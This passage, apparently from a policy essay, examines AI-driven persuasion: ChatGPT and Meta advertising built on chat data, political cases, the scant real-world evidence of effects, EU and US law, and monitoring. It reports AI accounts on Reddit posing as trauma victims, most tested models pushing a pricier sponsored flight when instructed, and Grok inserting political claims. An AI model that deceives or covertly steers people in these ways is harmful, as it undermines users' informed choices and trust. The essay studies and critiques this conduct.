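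OpenAI therefore has something like a profile of each user, and a closed loop in which reactions to one advertisement affect the choice of later ones. Advertisers pay it for views or clicks and can ask it to aim for outcomes such as purchases, but its documents don't describe any estimate of how an advertisement changes what a person wants.

No published experiment appears to have measured such a change either. Trade reports on sales are discouraging. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) describes a reasonable click rate but problems after the click, and MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) reports that many agencies weren't getting the results they expected.

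OpenAI promises that advertisers have no influence on ChatGPT's answers. This promise matters because, in the eBook experiment, a chatbot that argued for sponsored books sold far more of them than one that just listed them first. Some critics doubt that the promise will last. *How do ChatGPT ads work?*, an anonymous guide, cites a December 2025 report in The Information about internal mock-ups that could have given sponsored content priority in answers. OpenAI denied that the mock-ups reflected its plans. The guide also notes that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the advertising two days after its launch.

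If an operator wanted sponsored answers, most current models would probably comply. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight at about twice the price, and most of 23 leading models recommended it.

### Chat data and advertisements written for the viewer

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose advertisements, according to Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). When Meta announced the change, it said it wouldn't use conversations on subjects such as politics, religion or health this way. 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (2026) reported that a working group of Japan's communications ministry checked how four large companies handle user data and found that Meta uses adults' conversations for advertising.

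In June 2026, Meta announced that it would also use people's activity on other companies' apps and websites to personalise their feeds and the assistant's replies. Users can turn this off, but Meta will still collect the data, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*. Personalising feeds and replies is closer to what a steering agent would do than choosing advertisements is, because a feed post or a reply isn't labelled as an attempt to influence anyone. Meta's stated aim is personalisation, and nobody has shown that it uses the data to change opinions.

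IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, found that six of nine chatbots passed chat titles or links to outside trackers, and that 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after a user rejected cookies (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). A title such as "Can I afford the congestion charge?" would reveal a lot about the commuter. Montana is leading a multi-state investigation into the unproven allegation that Meta's Muse agent profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances (MadRobot, 2026, *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent*).

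Companies have also begun to generate or rewrite advertisements for each viewer. OpenAI is introducing a feature that adjusts an advertisement's wording to the conversation and translates it into the user's language, according to *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로* (최, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Meta aimed to automate ad creation by the end of 2026, with versions that vary by factors such as the viewer's location. In both cases, the known inputs are context and simple traits. Neither company has described a model of how a particular viewer's mind responds.

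OpenAI announced what may be the most persuasive of the new formats in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September 2026. After clicking an advertisement, a user can talk with a "Sponsored Agent", an AI agent that represents the business. These users have chosen to talk about the product, and AI persuaders have had their largest effects in long conversations with willing people. OpenAI hasn't published any results from its test of the format.

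### Political cases

Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked on American campaigns before the 2016 election, claimed to hold more than 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults and to tailor messages to their personalities. Investigators confirmed the data collection, but not that the messages were persuasive. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that a personality app had gathered data from at least 250,000 American Facebook users and at least 50 million of their friends, after promising users that it would not collect identifying information.

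Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's information commissioner, reported in 2020 that the 5,000 figure seemed exaggerated and that the company had mostly used widely available methods. Its models were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data, and some of its staff doubted them. Brad Parscale, who ran the Trump campaign's digital advertising, said the campaign hadn't used the personality profiles. No investigator measured whether the company's messages changed anyone's vote, and the later experiments on matching advertisements to personality found modest or disputed gains.

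GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the closest reported match to Bagley and Khoshnan's agent. In August 2025, the New York Times reported on company documents that researchers at Vanderbilt University had obtained. The documents describe a system that follows public debate, profiles individuals, generates content to suit them and adapts it to their responses. They also show that GoLaxy had collected information on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other public figures, and describe work aimed at audiences in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing psychological profiling. The documents are good evidence of the company's ambitions, but they may overstate its abilities, as Cambridge Analytica's marketing did. Nobody has published a measurement of GoLaxy's effect on opinion.

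In the University of Zurich case, by contrast, the effects were counted. From late 2024, researchers secretly ran AI accounts for about four months on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to anyone who changes it. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places them at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. GPT-4o reached only about the 78th when OpenAI had contractors rate its arguments on similar posts. Linch thinks the gap suggests that ordinary experiments understate what AI can do when it is free to lie.

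For some comments, the researchers also had a language model guess the original poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from earlier posts. In the draft they later withdrew, these personalised comments earned a mark about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%. Comments from another version, trained to imitate the forum's successful comments, earned one about 9% of the time, and ordinary users' comments about 3%. So guessing a person's traits added almost nothing to a generic argument here, as in most of the controlled experiments. The comparison with ordinary users is weaker because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to write human comments. A mark also doesn't show that a changed opinion lasted.

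On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on X about unrelated subjects such as baseball. This didn't require a profile of any user. xAI said somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person, so outsiders can't verify the explanation or the motive. Users noticed within hours because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. Nobody measured whether the claims persuaded anyone.

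### Missing effects outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found almost no visible effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections, although there should be some by now if AI is as persuasive as the large experiments suggest. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, lost badly, and did worse than their polling. Tadepalli also points to the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many operations replied to their own posts because they got no other replies.

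Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments are already paying attention, whereas a campaign has to get voters' attention first. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, 1.7% replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, 1,700 out of 100,000 voters would reply, and 170 to 340 would stay that long. Even if the chatbot persuaded one in ten of those who replied, the campaign would gain only 170 votes.

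Simon (2026) makes a similar argument about attention in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, citing Chen and colleagues. They estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A chatbot makes the argument nearly free, but the campaign still has to buy attention, so the total cost falls by only a quarter to a half.

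The argument about attention is strong, and the eight-week trial of a quietly persuasive assistant supports it. The election results are weaker evidence. Producing an advertisement more cheaply with AI doesn't make it more persuasive. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, and an error of that size could easily hide a one-point AI effect in either direction.

Covert influence is even harder to observe. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which are probably clumsier than average. The volunteers who moderate r/ChangeMyView learned about the Zurich accounts when the researchers told them, after the experiment had ended. Diffuse influence can escape notice even when it isn't secret. It took a randomised experiment to show that X's feed algorithm had changed some users' political views.

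An obvious weakness of this reply is that we would also expect to see no effects if there were none. The lack of visible effects is therefore a reason to be uncertain rather than evidence of hidden influence. Linch guesses that AI persuasion, broadly defined, is somewhere between the level of an average person and an average professional. Tadepalli explicitly excludes AI that controls a platform's recommendations, so we can infer little about the commuter's news app from the lack of visible effects.

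### Which practices the law covers

The EU's AI Act is the only main law covered here that was written with AI manipulation in mind. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble says that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't in itself a harmful manipulative practice.

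Other rules restrict the data, the payment or the disguise, and these are usually easier to prove.

| Practice | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing product advertisements from chats | Needs a valid legal basis; people can object to profiling for direct marketing | Mostly lawful if the company describes it honestly |
| Matching online political advertisements to individuals | Needs data collected from the person and separate, explicit consent; no profiling with sensitive data | Mostly lawful, with disclosure rules for paid advertisements and a ban on foreign spending in elections |
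| A chatbot that poses as a person | The AI Act requires disclosure | California bans it when the aim is to deceive people to win a sale or a vote |
| Choosing articles to sell a product | Unlawful if a trader misleads by omission | Unlawful if deceptive or unfair |
| Choosing articles to change a political view | Unlawful only if the AI Act's full test is met | Probably protected speech |

The EU's rules on targeting political advertisements have applied since October 2025 and led Meta and Google to stop accepting political advertising in the EU. This ended lawful uses along with the tailored ones. But the rules concern advertising, and a news app that ranks its own articles could argue that its choices are editorial.

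The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar limit. It bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but its definition of an advertisement covers only messages that somebody pays the platform to promote. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, found that only 543 of 1,346 advertisements were formal ones. Another 751 were undisclosed, such as videos that promote a product without saying so.

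American law gives companies much more freedom to engage in political persuasion. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, but not against political persuasion as such. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, though it left open whether this protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Since January 2026, Texas has banned intentionally building or deploying an AI system to incite self-harm, violence or crime, but the ban doesn't cover using one to win support for a congestion charge.

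In the political cases, too, regulators did not have to decide whether anybody was manipulated. The FTC acted against Cambridge Analytica for deceiving people to get their data, and the UK fined Facebook £500,000 for failing to protect that data. California's law on bots would be a poor fit for the Zurich accounts even if they had operated in California, because they were not used to seek a sale or a vote in an election.

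### Proving a violation when every item is lawful

Suppose a regulator suspects the commuter's news app of manipulating her through its choice of articles. Every article is accurate, and any newspaper might have published it. To apply the AI Act's ban, the regulator has to show that the selection of articles was a manipulative technique, that it impaired her judgement, that it changed her decision and that significant harm was likely.

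The technique is easiest to prove if the operator wrote down its aim, for example in code and records showing that the system was rewarded for raising support. A system trained only for clicks might shift opinions as a side effect, as in the recommender simulations, without leaving such evidence. The European Commission recognises in its guidelines on the ban that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, but the regulator would still have to prove what the system had learned.

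Impaired judgement is harder to show. The operator can answer that the app gave the commuter true and relevant information. The regulator would need the operator's records to show what the app withheld, such as the articles on cost.

Causation is also hard to prove for any one person. In the earlier example, a month of chosen articles raises support from 50% to 58%. If the app turned nobody against the charge, 50 of every 58 supporters would have supported it anyway, so the chance that the app changed a particular supporter's mind is 8 in 58, or about 14%. A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not would reject every individual claim, although the effect on the group is certain. The AI Act also covers distorting a group's behaviour, so a regulator could rely on the average effect. The regulator would still need a comparison group, ideally readers randomly assigned not to see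 the chosen articles.

In politics, the biggest obstacle to applying the Act may be showing significant harm. The Act's preamble emphasises physical, psychological and financial harm, and a voter who comes to support a traffic policy doesn't clearly suffer any of these. If the app instead led the commuter to borrow €30,000 for a car she couldn't afford, the harm would be clear. The law protects her better as a buyer than as a voter, because a regulator could also use EU consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm and can treat leaving out important information as misleading.

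An agent with a private language for each reader would make all of this harder, because investigators could learn little about one reader's feed from another's. But the models fitted to each reader would be unusually clear evidence if investigators obtained them, since a company has little innocent use for a file that predicts how to change one person's mind about a policy such as a congestion charge.

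### Monitoring the person to protect her

If no single article looks wrong, a defender might monitor the reader instead. Bagley and Khoshnan warned that such a monitor has to keep the same record of the commuter's views and reading that an agent needs to steer her. Someone who stole that record, or a government that took over the monitor, would already have the information needed to start steering her.

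EU data protection law gives political opinions special protection, so a monitor that tracks a person's political beliefs would usually need their explicit consent, which they might reasonably refuse. People may also read and speak less freely if they know their beliefs are being tracked, which would be a harm even if no one ever tried to manipulate them.

The monitor would also raise many false alarms, because people change their minds for good reasons. Suppose an agent is steering 1,000 of a city's 100,000 readers, and the monitor catches 800 of them. If a tenth of the other 99,000 change their views by as much over the same months, the monitor also flags 9,900 people who aren't being steered. About one alarm in 13 would be correct. To tell which ones, investigators would have to look more closely at what thousands of people had read and thought.

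Keeping the record on the commuter's own phone would reduce the risk of mass theft but not the false alarms. A regulator could avoid individual records by requiring the operator to run an experiment. The app would give a random group of readers an ordinary selection of articles, and an independent body would survey both groups anonymously. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. Detecting a 1-point shift with the same probability would take about 9,800 people in each group.

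This would work less well against an app that pushed some readers towards the charge and others against it, because the opposing effects could cancel out in the averages.
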